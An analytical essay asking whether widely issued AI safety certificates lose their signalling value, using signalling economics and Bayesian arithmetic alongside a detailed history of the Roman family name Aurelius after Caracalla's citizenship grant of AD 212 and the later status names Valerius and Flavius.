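# Do mass-issued AI safety certifications lose their meaning, as the Roman family name did after AD 212?

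## What a certificate tells its reader, and two ways it can stop

An AI safety certificate is a statement from an outside body, the certifier, that an AI system or the company that makes it meets some standard. It may be an audit report, a seal on a website, a tier such as silver or gold, or a formal certificate against a published standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI. The certifier examines the candidate and issues the certificate. Its readers are customers, investors, insurers and regulators, few of whom could examine the system themselves. If most of the field has certificates, can a reader still learn anything from them?

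The Roman empire went through an extreme version of this. In AD 212 the emperor Caracalla gave citizenship to nearly all its free inhabitants. Roman citizens carried a hereditary family name, or nomen, and millions of the new citizens took Caracalla's own, Aurelius. From then on, a stranger could learn almost nothing from the name about the bearer's descent. The stranger could still correctly conclude that the bearer was a citizen, but by then so was almost every other free person.

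Roman family names had become less informative in two ways. As a mark of citizenship, a family name had reached saturation, because nearly everyone had one and was entitled to it, so it no longer distinguished one person from another. As a mark of descent, the name Aurelius had undergone decoupling, because it had spread to people without that descent and so was no longer evidence of it. Both processes lower a mark's signalling value, which is how much seeing the mark should change a reader's estimate of how likely its holder is to have the property it stands for. The difference between them matters much more for safety certificates than it did for names. Customers can tolerate a saturated certificate because the products carrying it are still safe, but a decoupled certificate also appears on unsafe products.

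### Why certificates exist, and what keeps them honest

Sellers usually know more about their goods than buyers do. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that this can prevent trade altogether, using the example of second-hand cars, where a "lemon" is a bad one. Suppose that the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, that an owner values a car at its quality, and that a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. Every car ought to sell, but the buyer sees only the price. At a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth 1 or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is 0.5, which a buyer values at 0.75. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the better cars among those still on offer then leave the market too. At any price p between 0 and 2, the average quality is p/2 and a buyer will pay at most 3p/4, so no car sells.

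Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licences. He counted diplomas and even the Nobel Prize as certificates of this sort. In a passage on schools, he added that the certifying body must be credible. If employers distrust a school, its able graduates lose along with the rest.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to AI. A firm that pays for safety teams and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) describes its product in much the same way as a firm that pays for neither, so buyers discount both. Publishing its own test results does not solve this, because a firm that documents its system's weaknesses reveals them to competitors and potential plaintiffs, while a rival that publishes nothing avoids that risk. Outsiders also cannot verify what the firm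 discloses. The paper cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, of whom 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small, and the paper's publisher, the Digital Trust Council, argues for certification and so has an interest in this diagnosis. But the mechanism is Akerlof's, and it requires only that buyers cannot tell good systems from bad ones.

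A certificate solves the problem only if the makers of bad systems cannot easily get one too. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows that a signal can separate good candidates from bad only if it costs the good ones less. In the paper's example, weaker workers are worth 1 to an employer, and each unit of education costs them 1. Stronger workers are worth 2, and each unit costs them 1/2. Education does not make anyone more productive. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else. Weaker workers stay out if 2 − y* is less than 1, and stronger workers enrol if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2, and the employer can then tell each worker's ability from the diploma without error.

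If a unit of education costs weaker workers a₁ and stronger workers a₂, the requirements that separate the two groups lie between 1/a₁ and 1/a₂. Cutting both costs to a tenth moves that range from 1–2 units to 10–20. A diploma that requires 1.5 units then costs a weaker worker 0.15 and raises the wage by 1, so everyone gets one. The employer can restore the signal by requiring at least ten units. But if the two groups' costs also converge, the range closes and no requirement, however high, will separate them.

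A diploma can survive for a long time even if it doesn't distinguish stronger workers from weaker ones. Spence found a stable outcome in which all workers get the diploma because employers assume that anyone without it is a weaker worker. This requires only that y*, the diploma's cost to a weaker worker, be below 1 − q, where q is the share of weaker workers. Getting the diploma is sensible for each worker, even though employers learn nothing from it. A company that buys a safety seal because its customers would distrust a website without one may be in the same position.

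For an AI certificate, the relevant difficulty is passing the examination. The developer of a safe system has to document that it is safe, while the developer of an unsafe one has to repair it, find a more lenient certifier or fool a strict one. Spence's condition fails when lenient certifiers are plentiful or when convincing false evidence is easy to produce.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) documents such a failure on Freelancer.com, an online labour market where workers apply for short contracts with a price and a written proposal. The study measured how closely each proposal fitted the advertised job. Before language models such as ChatGPT were widely used, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher helped a worker as much as a $26 price cut, on bids of $30 to $250, and it also predicted that the worker would complete the job. Afterwards, employers were willing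 to pay much less for workers with tailored proposals, and the proposals no longer predicted completion.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines the AI writing tool that the site launched in April 2023. After the launch, the correlation between a letter's tailoring and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell which letters had been written with it, so careful writers benefited less from tailoring their letters. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores on the site, whose correlation with replies rose by 22%. This shift may favour established workers over newcomers.

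The evidence that the signal weakened is stronger than the evidence on how much harm followed. Galdin and Silbert simulate a market without any written signal and find that employers hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues observed the months after the real launch and found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion, though they call that result preliminary.

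In theory, AI assistance doesn't have to make a signal worthless. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models AI as saving weaker candidates more effort than stronger ones. Sometimes the two groups then submit the same work. In other cases strong candidates still stand out, but they have to produce so much more that the extra effort can outweigh what AI saved them. Evidence for which AI is a poor substitute, such as a supervised work trial, separates the groups if the reader can demand enough of it. A partial increase can backfire. Vaccari constructs a case in which a higher minimum capacity for such trials shrinks the market for helping strong candidates, so the AI provider turns to helping weak ones and the two groups become indistinguishable. Vaccari shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often. The contrast between letters and trials is still useful for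 AI certificates. An audit that relies on the developer's own documents resembles the cover letter, and one in which the certifier runs its own tests is closer to the work trial.

### A thousand AI systems

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what a certificate is worth to its reader. It needs three numbers. The base rate, b, is the share of all candidates that are safe, certified or not. The pass rate for safe systems is t. The false-pass rate, f, is the share of unsafe systems that get the certificate anyway. Then

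P(safe | certified) = t × b / [t × b + f × (1 − b)].

Suppose 400 of 1,000 AI systems are safe, and a strict test passes 90% of the safe systems and 5% of the unsafe ones. The certifier then issues 360 certificates to safe systems and 30 to unsafe ones. Of the 390 certified systems, 92% are safe, so a certificate should raise a reader's estimate of the chance that a system is safe from 40% to 92%.

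Suppose next that the certifier relaxes the test for the same systems, so that it passes 98% of the safe ones and 80% of the unsafe ones. The number of certificates more than doubles, to 872, and only 45% of the holders are safe. Seeing the mark should raise a reader's estimate that a system is safe from 40% to just 45%, so the mark is hardly worth checking.

Finally, suppose the test stays strict but the industry improves, so that 900 of the 1,000 systems are safe. The certifier now issues 815 certificates, and 99% of the holders are safe. A certificate therefore raises the reader's estimate that a system is safe from 90% to 99%.

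| | Strict test, 40% of systems safe | Lax test, 40% safe | Strict test, 90% safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems that pass | 360 of 400 | 392 of 400 | 810 of 900 |
| Unsafe systems that pass | 30 of 600 | 480 of 600 | 5 of 100 |
| Certificates issued | 390 | 872 | 815 |
| Share of holders that are safe | 92% | 45% | 99% |
| Share of non-holders that are safe | 7% | 6% | 49% |
| Mutual information | 0.61 bits | 0.06 bits | 0.24 bits |

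The last row gives a single figure for how well the certificate sorts the field. Mutual information is the average amount by which a reader's uncertainty about safety shrinks on learning whether a system holds the certificate. If a share p of some group is safe, the uncertainty about a member of that group, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The reader's uncertainty about whether a system is safe, H, is 1 bit when the odds are even and 0 when the answer is certain. With the strict test and 400 safe systems out of 1,000, the reader starts with H(0.4), or 0.97 bits. After the test, the uncertainty is 0.39 bits for each of the 390 certified systems and 0.35 bits for each of the 610 uncertified ones, an average of 0.37. Certification therefore reduces the reader's uncertainty by an average of 0.61 bits, calculated from the unrounded figures.

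Both of the widely held certificates score lower, for different reasons. The lax test removes only 0.06 of the reader's 0.97 bits of uncertainty, about 6%, because a safe system is only 1.2 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. In the improved industry, the test distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones as well as it ever did, with a safe system 18 times as likely to pass. The certificate there removes about half of the reader's uncertainty, but the reader has only 0.47 bits to begin with.

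The lax test is a case of decoupling and the improved industry is a case of saturation, and only decoupling misleads. A reader who remembers the strict test will assume that any certified system has a 92% probability of being safe. Under the lax test that reader is badly wrong, since 480 of the 872 holders are unsafe. In the improved industry the same reader slightly underestimates how likely a certified system is to be safe. Mutual information does not capture this difference, because it measures how well the certificate separates safe systems from unsafe ones, not what share of the holders are safe. If every system held the certificate, mutual information would be zero whether all of them were safe or only 400.

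A reader also learns from a missing certificate, and in the improved industry learns more from it than from a certificate. Only 49% of the uncertified systems there are safe, against 90% of the whole field. A buyer who refuses all uncertified systems avoids 95 of the 100 unsafe ones but also turns away 90 safe ones. Under the lax test, a missing certificate is an even worse sign, since just 6% of uncertified systems are safe, but refusing them screens out only 120 of the 600 unsafe systems. All this assumes that every developer applies for certification. Where certification is voluntary, a missing certificate is weaker evidence, because the developer may never have applied.

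Even a careful, honest certifier can have a high false-pass rate if the test measures the wrong thing. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) reports an experiment on how people choose among AI systems in a simulated market. Quality in that market has two components, and some low-quality systems match the good ones on one of them. A label that covered only that component would pass those low-quality systems every time.

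### When readers do not know how strict the test is

The arithmetic so far assumes that the reader knows the pass rates. Most readers see only the badge, so they have to guess both how strict the test was and how good the product is. *Label Confusion* (Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon, 2011) models this problem for environmental labels and calls the result the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke about refusing to join any club that would accept him.

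The model starts with one firm and one label. The firm's product has a quality between 0 and 1, and the label has a standard between 0 and 1, independent of that quality. The firm knows both numbers, but consumers know only how likely the various values are. The firm may take the label, at a fixed cost, only if its quality reaches the standard. Every holder therefore meets the standard, so there are no false passes in the sense of the earlier example, but consumers do not know how low the standard is.

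Suppose that every value of quality and of the standard is equally likely, so that consumers begin by estimating both at 1/2. If they knew the standard, a label would on average raise their estimate of quality to 3/4. If they do not know it, the label raises the estimate only to 2/3, because a pass also suggests that the test is easy, and they lower their estimate of the standard from 1/2 to 1/3. The lack of a label also lowers their estimate of quality less, to 1/3 rather than the average of 1/4 under a known standard.

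A single labelled product can lower buyers' opinion of the label, and the effect is strongest when the holder has a poor reputation. A low-emission label on a large sports utility vehicle lowers a buyer's opinion of the label more than it raises their opinion of the car. This is a problem for certification because a firm with a bad reputation and a good product would gain the most from a standard that readers understood.

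When many firms can seek the same label, consumers can infer its standard from the share of firms that hold it, provided that every qualifying firm takes the label and consumers know how quality varies across the field. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a label on 20% of products implies a standard of 0.8 and an average quality of 0.9 among holders. A label on 80% of products implies a standard of 0.2 and an average of 0.6. A reader can therefore infer that a common label is easy to get, but only under those two conditions. The first often fails, because certification costs money and firms may all do without a label that nobody expects them to have.

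Competing labels make each label less informative. Harbaugh and colleagues suppose that each firm displays the toughest label it can earn, while consumers cannot tell the tough labels from the easy ones. Any label then shows only that the firm met the easiest standard. In the example with even odds, a label raises the estimate of quality from 0.5 to 0.67 when there is one scheme, 0.58 when there are four and 0.54 when there are ten. As the number of schemes grows, the information in a label approaches zero. Firms with good reputations may still pay for one because having no label would look very bad, much as Spence's workers keep acquiring a diploma that conveys no information. When the paper appeared, one website listed 363 environmental labelling schemes.

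Firms also choose a label based on who else carries it. Disreputable firms want the label that reputable firms carry, while reputable firms want to avoid being grouped with disreputable ones, even if that means passing up the label with the tougher standard. A new certifier therefore has a reason to recruit well-known firms first. As a remedy, Harbaugh and colleagues favour a single label that everyone expects a qualifying firm to hold, whether by law or by custom. Such a label helps even when its exact standard remains unclear, because firms can no longer choose among schemes and readers can learn the standard from experience.

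The condition that readers know how quality varies is the hard one to meet for AI safety, because people disagree about how many systems are safe. In the example of a thousand systems, 87% hold the certificate under the lax test and 82% in the improved industry. A reader who knows only the share certified and believes that most systems are unsafe will conclude in both cases that the test is easy. In the improved industry that conclusion is wrong, and it penalises developers who earned their certificates.

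Retesting a few certified systems can settle whether the industry has improved or the test is lax, which counting certificates cannot do. Suppose an independent laboratory with a reliable method picks ten certified systems at random and retests them. All ten would turn out to be safe about 94% of the time in the improved industry, but only about once in 3,000 attempts under the lax test.

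## The Roman family name before and after the grant of citizenship in 212

A male Roman citizen in Cicero's day usually had three names, as in Marcus Porcius Cato. Marcus is the praenomen, a personal name from a very small stock. *What's in a Name?* (Salway, 1994) lists just seventeen with standard abbreviations. Porcius is the nomen, which children inherited from their father. The fourth-century grammarian Diomedes defined the nomen as the name that declares the origin of a family or clan. Cato is the cognomen, which distinguished one Porcius from another.

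Foreigners had no equivalent of the nomen. A Greek speaker had one name and added his father's, so a man in Egypt might be called Zosimus, son of Leonides. A hereditary family name therefore identified a citizen in everyday dealings. The emperor Claudius (AD 41–54) forbade foreigners to use Roman family names and, according to his biographer Suetonius, beheaded people who falsely claimed citizenship.

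### How a provincial got the name

Free Italians were already citizens by Claudius's time, so new citizens came mainly from the provinces and from slavery. Lavan (2016), in *The Spread of Roman Citizenship, 14-212 CE*, identifies five main routes to citizenship. A foreigner could become a citizen by serving 25 years in the auxiliary regiments or 26 in the fleet. A local magistrate could qualify by holding office if his town had a privilege called the Latin right. The emperor could enfranchise an individual or a whole community. Slaves became citizens when a citizen formally freed them.

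Emperors could scrutinise individual grants of citizenship closely. A bronze tablet from Banasa in Morocco, the Tabula Banasitana, preserves a file on the leading family of the Zegrenses, a Mauretanian people. Their chief, Aurelius Iulianus, wanted citizenship for his wife and children, and in about 177 the emperors Marcus Aurelius and Commodus consulted their council about the claim. They granted it on condition that the people's own rights and the treasury's taxes were unaffected. Buraselis (2007), in *Die Konsequenzen der Constitutio Antoniniana*, takes the tablet as evidence of a cautious policy, because its text stresses the exceptional services that justified the favour.

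Citizens had other ways to prove their status. A discharged soldier might own a diploma, an official copy of his grant of citizenship. Full citizens belonged to one of Rome's voting tribes and could write the tribe's name after their father's. By the time of the emperors the tribes had almost no political power, and most people used the tribe's name only to prove citizenship. Birth certificates and signet rings could also serve as proof.

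These checks sometimes failed. The historian Cassius Dio reports that under Claudius many people bought citizenship from the empress Messalina and the emperor's freedmen. Some non-citizens also had a Roman family name without deceiving anyone. Slaves whose owners freed them informally, or before the age of 30, usually became Junian Latins, who had a lower status than citizens but the same three names. In Egypt, as van Minnen notes in *Romans in Egypt before the Constitutio Antoniniana*, Lucius Pompeius Niger had a full Roman name and still paid the poll tax, which citizens did not owe. Even while the state guarded the family name, then, some people who had one were not citizens, and a careful reader would have looked for the tribe as well.

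The Roman family name had weakened as evidence of blood descent long before 212. A freed slave took the former owner's family name. According to Buraselis, provincials granted citizenship could choose theirs but usually took the reigning emperor's. Van Minnen finds that former slaves were the largest group of Romans in Alexandria a generation after Rome annexed Egypt in 30 BC, and that many of the men there called Gaius Iulius were freedmen of the emperor Augustus. A second-century Iulius was much more likely to descend from someone a Iulius had freed or granted citizenship than from Julius Caesar's clan.

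The name still connected a family from its first citizen onwards. Sons and daughters inherited it, so it linked brothers and cousins and distinguished them from neighbours who had a different name.

### How many people already had it

The effect of the grant depends on the share of free people who were already citizens. Twentieth-century historians often thought this share was high. A. N. Sherwin-White, who wrote the standard history of Roman citizenship, described its spread as a flood tide, and Jochen Bleicken thought that most inhabitants of the empire were citizens before Caracalla's edict. On that view, the edict was largely symbolic.

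Lavan tested the idea by simulating the growth of the citizen population year by year from AD 14 to 212. The model has 41 inputs, including the size of the army, the number of towns with the Latin right and the rate at which owners freed their slaves. Many are very uncertain, so Lavan gave each input a range wide enough to be confident of including the true value. The range for slaves, for example, was 6% to 20% of the provincial population. A computer then picked a random value from each range, calculated the share of citizens in 212, and repeated this 50,000 times.

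In 95% of these runs, between 15% and 33% of free provincials were citizens just before the grant. The median was 23%. Setting every input to its most extreme value at once gave limits of 7% and 85%, but almost no combination of inputs produced a result close to either.

The estimate depends on Lavan's judgement of each range, and Lavan presents it as preliminary. It is more reliable as an upper limit than as a lower one, because wherever the model had to simplify, Lavan chose assumptions that produce more citizens or a wider spread of results. Studies of single provinces also suggest that citizenship spread slowly. For Egypt, van Minnen offers an "educated guess" of 300,000 Romans in 212, about 5% of the population, with two thirds of them in Alexandria. In *Quantifying the spread of Roman citizenship in the province of Asia*, Lavan (2021) argues that the share of citizens in many cities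 of western Turkey may have levelled off or even fallen during the second century, partly because emperors made fewer grants.

Caracalla's edict multiplied the share of citizens among free provincials by between three and seven. In Lavan's central scenario, with 51 million people in the provinces, about 34 million became citizens at once. *The Army and the Spread of Roman Citizenship* (2019) estimates that two centuries of army service had produced between 0.9 and 1.6 million citizens.

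### The edict of 212

Historians call the edict the Constitutio Antoniniana, after Caracalla's official name, Marcus Aurelius Severus Antoninus. Its text probably survives in a Greek translation on Papyrus Giessen 40, a sheet from Egypt. The left side of the first column is missing, which leaves gaps in most of its sentences, but the main clause is legible. In it, Caracalla gives Roman citizenship to everyone in the Roman world, with one exception.

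The word for the excepted group has lost its first letters. Editors usually restore it as *dediticii*, people who had surrendered to Rome and who ranked lowest among the free. The grammar doesn't make clear what they were excluded from. Rizakis (2011), in *La diffusion des processus d'adaptation onomastique*, assumes that it was citizenship itself, but the exception may apply only to the clause just before it, in which Caracalla left certain existing rights in force. The group was probably small in any case. Ulpian, a leading lawyer of the time, wrote without qualification that the edict made the inhabitants of the Roman world citizens. But a few peoples on the frontier, such as the Baquates of Mauretania, remained foreigners.

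Proposed dates for the citizenship edict have ranged from early 212 to late 214. In *Three Edicts of Caracalla?*, van Minnen (2016) argues for 11 July 212. Editors since 1910 had treated the text at the top of the second column of the papyrus as a separate decree about exiles. Van Minnen sees no break between the columns and reads this text as the end of the citizenship edict. A note beneath it records publication on 11 July 212. This argument depends on the layout of a sheet that has lost several lines, but a gravestone from Lydia, in western Turkey, independently rules out the late dates. It is dated 3 March 213 and gives every member of a family the name Aurelius or Aurelia.

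Caracalla's motives are harder to establish. Cassius Dio, who hated him, wrote that the aim was revenue, since only citizens paid the 5% taxes on inheritances and on the freeing of slaves. In the papyrus, Caracalla says he wants to thank the gods for saving him from some danger and to bring them new worshippers. The danger was probably the plot he attributed to his brother and co-emperor Geta, whom he had murdered around the end of 211.

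Modern historians disagree about how far to believe Dio. Van Minnen cites one who calls the tax story a "malicious invention" and others who take it seriously. The two motives are compatible, and we cannot tell from the surviving evidence how much each mattered. Either would have been a reason to enfranchise as many people as possible, since more citizens would pay more tax and offer more thanks to the gods. Neither purpose required examining candidates the way the council had examined the family of Aurelius Iulianus.

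### Aurelius becomes the default

The new citizens generally took Caracalla's family name, Aurelius. In August 215 a man previously called Zosimus, son of Leonides, signed himself Aurelius Zosimus and attributed the change to the emperor's "divine gift". Salway calls Aurelius the default nomen after 212, a family name for anyone who had no other.

Two inscriptions from Rome illustrate how quickly the name Marcus Aurelius spread among soldiers. A dedication of July 210 preserves 802 names, of which 39, or just under 5%, are Marcus Aurelius. On a list of praetorians, the emperor's guard, from June 227, 19 of the 20 names are. With so few names, the true share could be as low as 75%, even if the sample were random. The guard may also have been taking more recruits from the Danube region by then, which would have raised the figure without any change in the wider population. But the Danube provinces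 had housed legions for generations, so it is still striking that so many recruits from there could be new citizens.

Aurelius also became a common family name in other places after the grant. In the province of Noricum, roughly modern Austria, counts collected by Buraselis include 23 Aurelii from before 212 and 101 from after it. Rizakis finds that at Odessos, on the Black Sea, Aurelii made up 89% of the young men on one list of trainees and all of those on another within a decade of the grant. At Thessalonica, they made up 65% of a list from the games of 252–253. In Athens, where more people had already been citizens, their share ranged from 20% to 71% across lists.

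Aurelius was much less common in regions that had become Roman early. Buraselis reports relatively few Aurelii in Spain and southern Gaul, and some of those in Gaul probably descended from Aurelii of the Republic. A reader in Spain could therefore still learn something from a family name, while a reader in rural Egypt could learn almost nothing.

### What the name no longer conveyed

The two inscriptions from Rome show how far the name became separated from descent. About a twentieth of the men on the list of 210 had the names Marcus Aurelius, compared with all but one on the list of 227. The names stopped identifying a single family among emperors too. Seven of the thirteen emperors between Gallienus and Diocletian, who came to power in 284, had them. They included Carus and his sons Carinus and Numerian, but also Probus, who ruled just before them and belonged to another family.

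New citizens passed the name on to their children but did not regard it as a statement about ancestry. They continued to show descent in the Greek way, through the names of their parents. In 229 four Egyptian farmers applied together for a loan of seed corn. All four were called Aurelius, and the rest of the formula distinguished them, as in Aurelius Copreus, son of Saras, and Aurelius Papontos, son of Cornelius. The application also includes their mothers' names, which was the custom in Egypt but contrary to Roman practice.

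Some families that had been citizens before the grant then gave up their distinctive names. One was the family of Marcus Lucretius Diogenes, also in Egypt, whose nomen proved their earlier citizenship. A generation after 212, his descendants in the male line appear in documents simply as Aurelius. Salway explains that such a family had kept up its Roman name as a badge of citizenship and had little reason to preserve it once nobody needed the badge. Aurelius became still less useful to a reader, because it now covered old citizens as well as new ones.

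After 212 the name was saturated as a sign of citizenship but remained true, because the edict that gave out the name also conferred citizenship. The measure of uncertainty from the example of the thousand AI systems shows roughly how much information was lost. If 15% to 33% of free provincials were citizens before 212, a reader who met one of them faced between 0.6 and 0.9 bits of uncertainty about that person's status. A name that marked citizens perfectly would have removed all of that uncertainty, but after 212 there was almost none for it to remove.

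The grant did not cover slaves, however, and they still had no nomen. If slaves made up 6% to 20% of the provincial population, a perfect mark of citizenship would still have resolved between 0.3 and 0.7 bits of uncertainty about whether a stranger was slave or free. The name, which had separated Romans from foreigners, now mainly separated free people from slaves.

Citizenship before 212 had also suggested something about a person's culture. Claudius took it away from an envoy from Lycia, in southern Turkey, who could not understand a question in Latin. Veterans had spent 25 years under Roman officers, and freed slaves had lived in Roman households. A farmer who became a citizen overnight had done neither, so the nomen also stopped being evidence of familiarity with Roman ways. An emperor's decree could make someone a citizen without making them fluent in Latin, and a certifier can similarly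 issue a certificate without making a system safe. Universal certification without examination would therefore resemble what happened to the name as evidence of Latin, rather than as evidence of citizenship.

The other proofs of citizenship soon fell out of use. There is no evidence that the authorities ever enrolled the new citizens in voting tribes, and by the second half of the third century tribes had disappeared from ordinary inscriptions. Two families in Italy still recorded their tribes in the fourth century, perhaps to show how old their citizenship was. The last known birth certificate dates from 25 January 240, and Salway, citing another scholar, reports that finds of signet rings stop in the middle of the century. These dates fit the explanation that people stopped keeping proof of citizenship once everyone had it. They are weak evidence on their own, because the third century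 was turbulent and fewer documents of many kinds survive from it.

### Telling old citizens from new

For about a generation, an attentive reader could still tell the two groups apart by how people used the name. The best evidence is an AD 219 roster from Dura-Europos, a garrison town on the Euphrates. It lists the men of the Twentieth Cohort of Palmyrenes, an auxiliary regiment made up mostly of new citizens. The clerk seems to have written "Aurel." down the middle of the page for every soldier and then filled in the rest, which produced three kinds of entry.

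| Entry in the roster | What follows "Aurel." | Probable status before 212 |
|---|---|---|
| Aurel. Flavius Euclides | An older family name, then a cognomen | Already a citizen, or a Latin |
| Aurel. Males Matthana | A personal name, then the father's name | Foreigner |
| Aurel. Marcus Victor | A praenomen, then a cognomen | Possibly already an Aurelius |

Euclides already had a family name, Flavius, and the clerk put Aurelius in front of it. A man named Males had never had a family name, so his father's name, Matthana, comes last in his entry. Entries like Males's far outnumber those like Euclides's. The third kind of entry is rare, and the explanation for it is a conjecture. A soldier who was already an Aurelius before 212 would have become "Aurel. Aurelius Victor", and the clerk may have used his praenomen to avoid the repetition.

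One roster cannot establish a rule, even for this regiment. Rizakis points out that the clerks at Dura omitted Aurelius from a list of 217–219 and from another of about 222, then used it again in 225. The choice apparently depended on the clerk, his superiors or circumstances now unknown. A reader could sort the men by the form of their names using the roster of 219, but could not even tell from the list of about 222 that they were all Aurelii.

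At Olympia, one man appears to have used the neglected praenomen to set himself apart from the new citizens. He is Aurelius Hygeinus in a list of temple staff from before the grant. In the list made just after it, by which time his formerly foreign colleagues were also Aurelii, he is Marcus Aurelius Hyginus, with three names like the other established citizens. Rizakis accepts the distinction in this case but warns against applying it elsewhere. In Athens and Sparta, people who had been citizens before 212 sometimes used two names and sometimes three.

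New citizens could also copy the old credentials. The 19 Aurelii on the praetorian list of 227 all describe themselves as sons of a Marcus and members of the Flavian tribe, in the traditional formula. Their fathers probably were called Marcus by then, because they had become citizens in the same year as their sons. But the Flavian tribe almost certainly never existed. Either the soldiers wanted to look like established Romans or the stonecutter wanted a tidy inscription. Before the grant, a tribe had been better proof of full citizenship than the nomen. Here, a reader who knows the genuine tribes can tell from the invented one that these men were new citizens.

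In Egypt the contrast remained visible for some years. The farmers of 229 sent their request to Marcus Lollius Leonides, the steward of the imperial land they wanted to sow. His family name was not Aurelius, and his full name took the Roman form, without his father's name at the end. After 212 an unusual nomen was better evidence of old citizenship than Aurelius was of any particular status. It was not conclusive, since new citizens could choose a name other than Aurelius and slaves freed after the grant took their former owner's name. Unusual nomina also became rarer as families like that of Lucretius Diogenes stopped using them.

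### Whether the family name was declining anyway

Caracalla's grant of citizenship may not fully explain the decline of the family name, or nomen. Salway considers the main puzzle in the later history of Roman names to be why the cognomen replaced the nomen as the name that sources record most consistently. Modern reference works reflect the change. The one for the first three centuries lists eminent people by nomen, and its successor, for the fourth to the seventh, lists them by their last name, usually the cognomen. Earlier scholars attributed the change to Greek influence, Christianity or looser legal control over names.

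The shift began before 212. By about AD 100 families had stopped varying the praenomen, so brothers often shared one and only the cognomen distinguished them. Citizenship grants by successive emperors had also filled the provinces with people called Iulius, Claudius and Flavius. Even the nomen and cognomen together did not always distinguish people. The roster at Dura contains two men called Iulius Marinus, and the clerk had to label the second one "the other".

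But a name that people no longer use in conversation can still carry information in writing. The dedication of 210 contains many different family names, a century after the praenomen had stopped being useful. The later pattern also varies with the mix of old and new citizens. In parts of Italy, among the western aristocracy and in a few isolated communities, where old citizens set the custom, families kept their inherited nomina for centuries. One example is Iulia Rogatiana, who died at Volubilis in Morocco in 655. Where new citizens were the majority, Aurelius replaced the old names within a generation or two. The rise of the cognomen does not easily explain this difference, although regions with many old citizens also had stronger Latin traditions, and the two influences are hard to separate.

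The most likely explanation combines the two. The cognomen already identified people, so they could drop the nomen without confusion, and because of the grant they no longer needed it to prove their status. Officials still expected citizens to have a nomen, so people gave Aurelius when they needed one and otherwise left it out. In the fourth century the historian Ammianus Marcellinus used the word "praenomen" for what had once been the nomen. The *Historia Augusta*, a collection of imperial biographies from the same period, is unreliable even for the family names of third-century emperors. By then men in imperial service were using the nomen in a new way, adopting Valerius, and later Flavius, to show their rank.

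## The names that replaced it as marks of rank

Once nearly every free person was a citizen, Romans began to use family names to distinguish people who held a post under the emperor from those who did not. Salway (1994), in *The Creation of the Roman State, AD 200-340*, traces the change to the way new citizens understood the nomen, or family name. Because the name Aurelius did not signify ancestry to them, a man who exchanged it for a more impressive name gave up nothing he valued. From the late third century, men entering the emperor's service made this exchange, taking the name Valerius at first and Flavius later. Salway calls such a name a status nomen.

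Both names came from emperors. Diocletian was originally Gaius Valerius Diocles. He had no sons, and when he made his fellow officer Maximian co-emperor in 286, each man added the other's family name to his own, as if they were brothers. In 293 they appointed two junior emperors, who also added Valerius to their names. Men from different families now shared a family name because they shared an office, and this may have given their officials the idea.

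Provincials had occasionally honoured an emperor in this way before. Under Hadrian (117–138), some leading men of cities around the Aegean who did not owe him their citizenship put his names, Publius Aelius, in front of their own as a personal gesture towards a patron. Under Diocletian and his successors the practice became regular, and it followed appointments closely enough for a reader to infer the post from the name.

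Flavius was the family name of Constantine, who came to power in 306 as Marcus Flavius Valerius Constantinus. After a civil war in 316 he left Valerius out of his sons' names, to stress that they would rule by right of blood. His rival Licinius, who held the eastern provinces, kept calling the boys Valerii. When Constantine defeated Licinius in 324, Flavius became the higher name throughout the empire. It outlasted his dynasty because most later emperors came from military families and had already become Flavii through their service.

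### A name that came with the job

A papyrus from Oxyrhynchus, a city in Egypt, mentions an Aurelius Dioscurides Iulianus in the autumn of 315. By 322 or 323 he was the city's curator, the official who supervised its affairs, and he appears in documents as Valerius Dioscurides Iulianus, though his ancestry had not changed. He became a Valerius rather than a Flavius because Licinius still ruled Egypt.

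Keenan (1983) writes in *An Afterthought on the Names Flavius and Aurelius* that, in the later Egyptian system, Flavius belonged to definite categories of the population and Aurelius was available to everyone else. Those categories were people who held an imperial dignity or administrative office and people who worked in the imperial service, including soldiers.

The name Flavius followed the same rules as the rank it marked. A man took it when he received his post. His wife could share it, and a law of 392 states that a husband's honours raise his wife. Children inherited it only if they inherited the rank, which happened only in the most illustrious families. The parents and children of soldiers called Flavius were often Aurelii, so a soldier could have a different family name from both his father and his son, even though the nomen had existed before 212 to connect them.

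Keenan thought that the emperor granted the name to each man by individual letter, but Salway argues that it simply came with certain appointments. The evidence fits Salway's view better. He knows of only one man who commented on receiving the emperor's "sacred name", a guards officer who mentioned it in a verse inscription at Abla in southern Spain. If every holder had received a personal letter from the emperor, more would probably have boasted about it.

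Readers could often recognise a status nomen by its position, because Valerius came last among a man's family names and Flavius came first. A provincial governor called Marcus Aurelius Valerius Valentinus had probably added Valerius when he was appointed. Gaius Flavius Caelius Urbanus, the son of one of Constantine's chief ministers, had the imperial name Flavius before his inherited family name, Caelius.

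### What the Egyptian papyri show

Egypt's dry climate has preserved thousands of contracts, petitions and tax records, so historians can compare the names of people who dealt with each other. In three articles between 1973 and 1983, Keenan showed that from the fourth century to the eighth a Flavius generally outranked an Aurelius in the same document. Clerks relied on this pattern when preparing loan contracts. Drawing on Keenan's work, Salway describes some drafts and model texts that call the lender Flavius and the borrower Aurelius but still have blanks for their personal names.

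Clerks prepared the forms before they knew who would use them, so the drafts are good evidence of what clerks expected but weaker evidence of how often they were right. Ten years after the first article, though, Keenan reported that other specialists accepted the system, with occasional anomalies.

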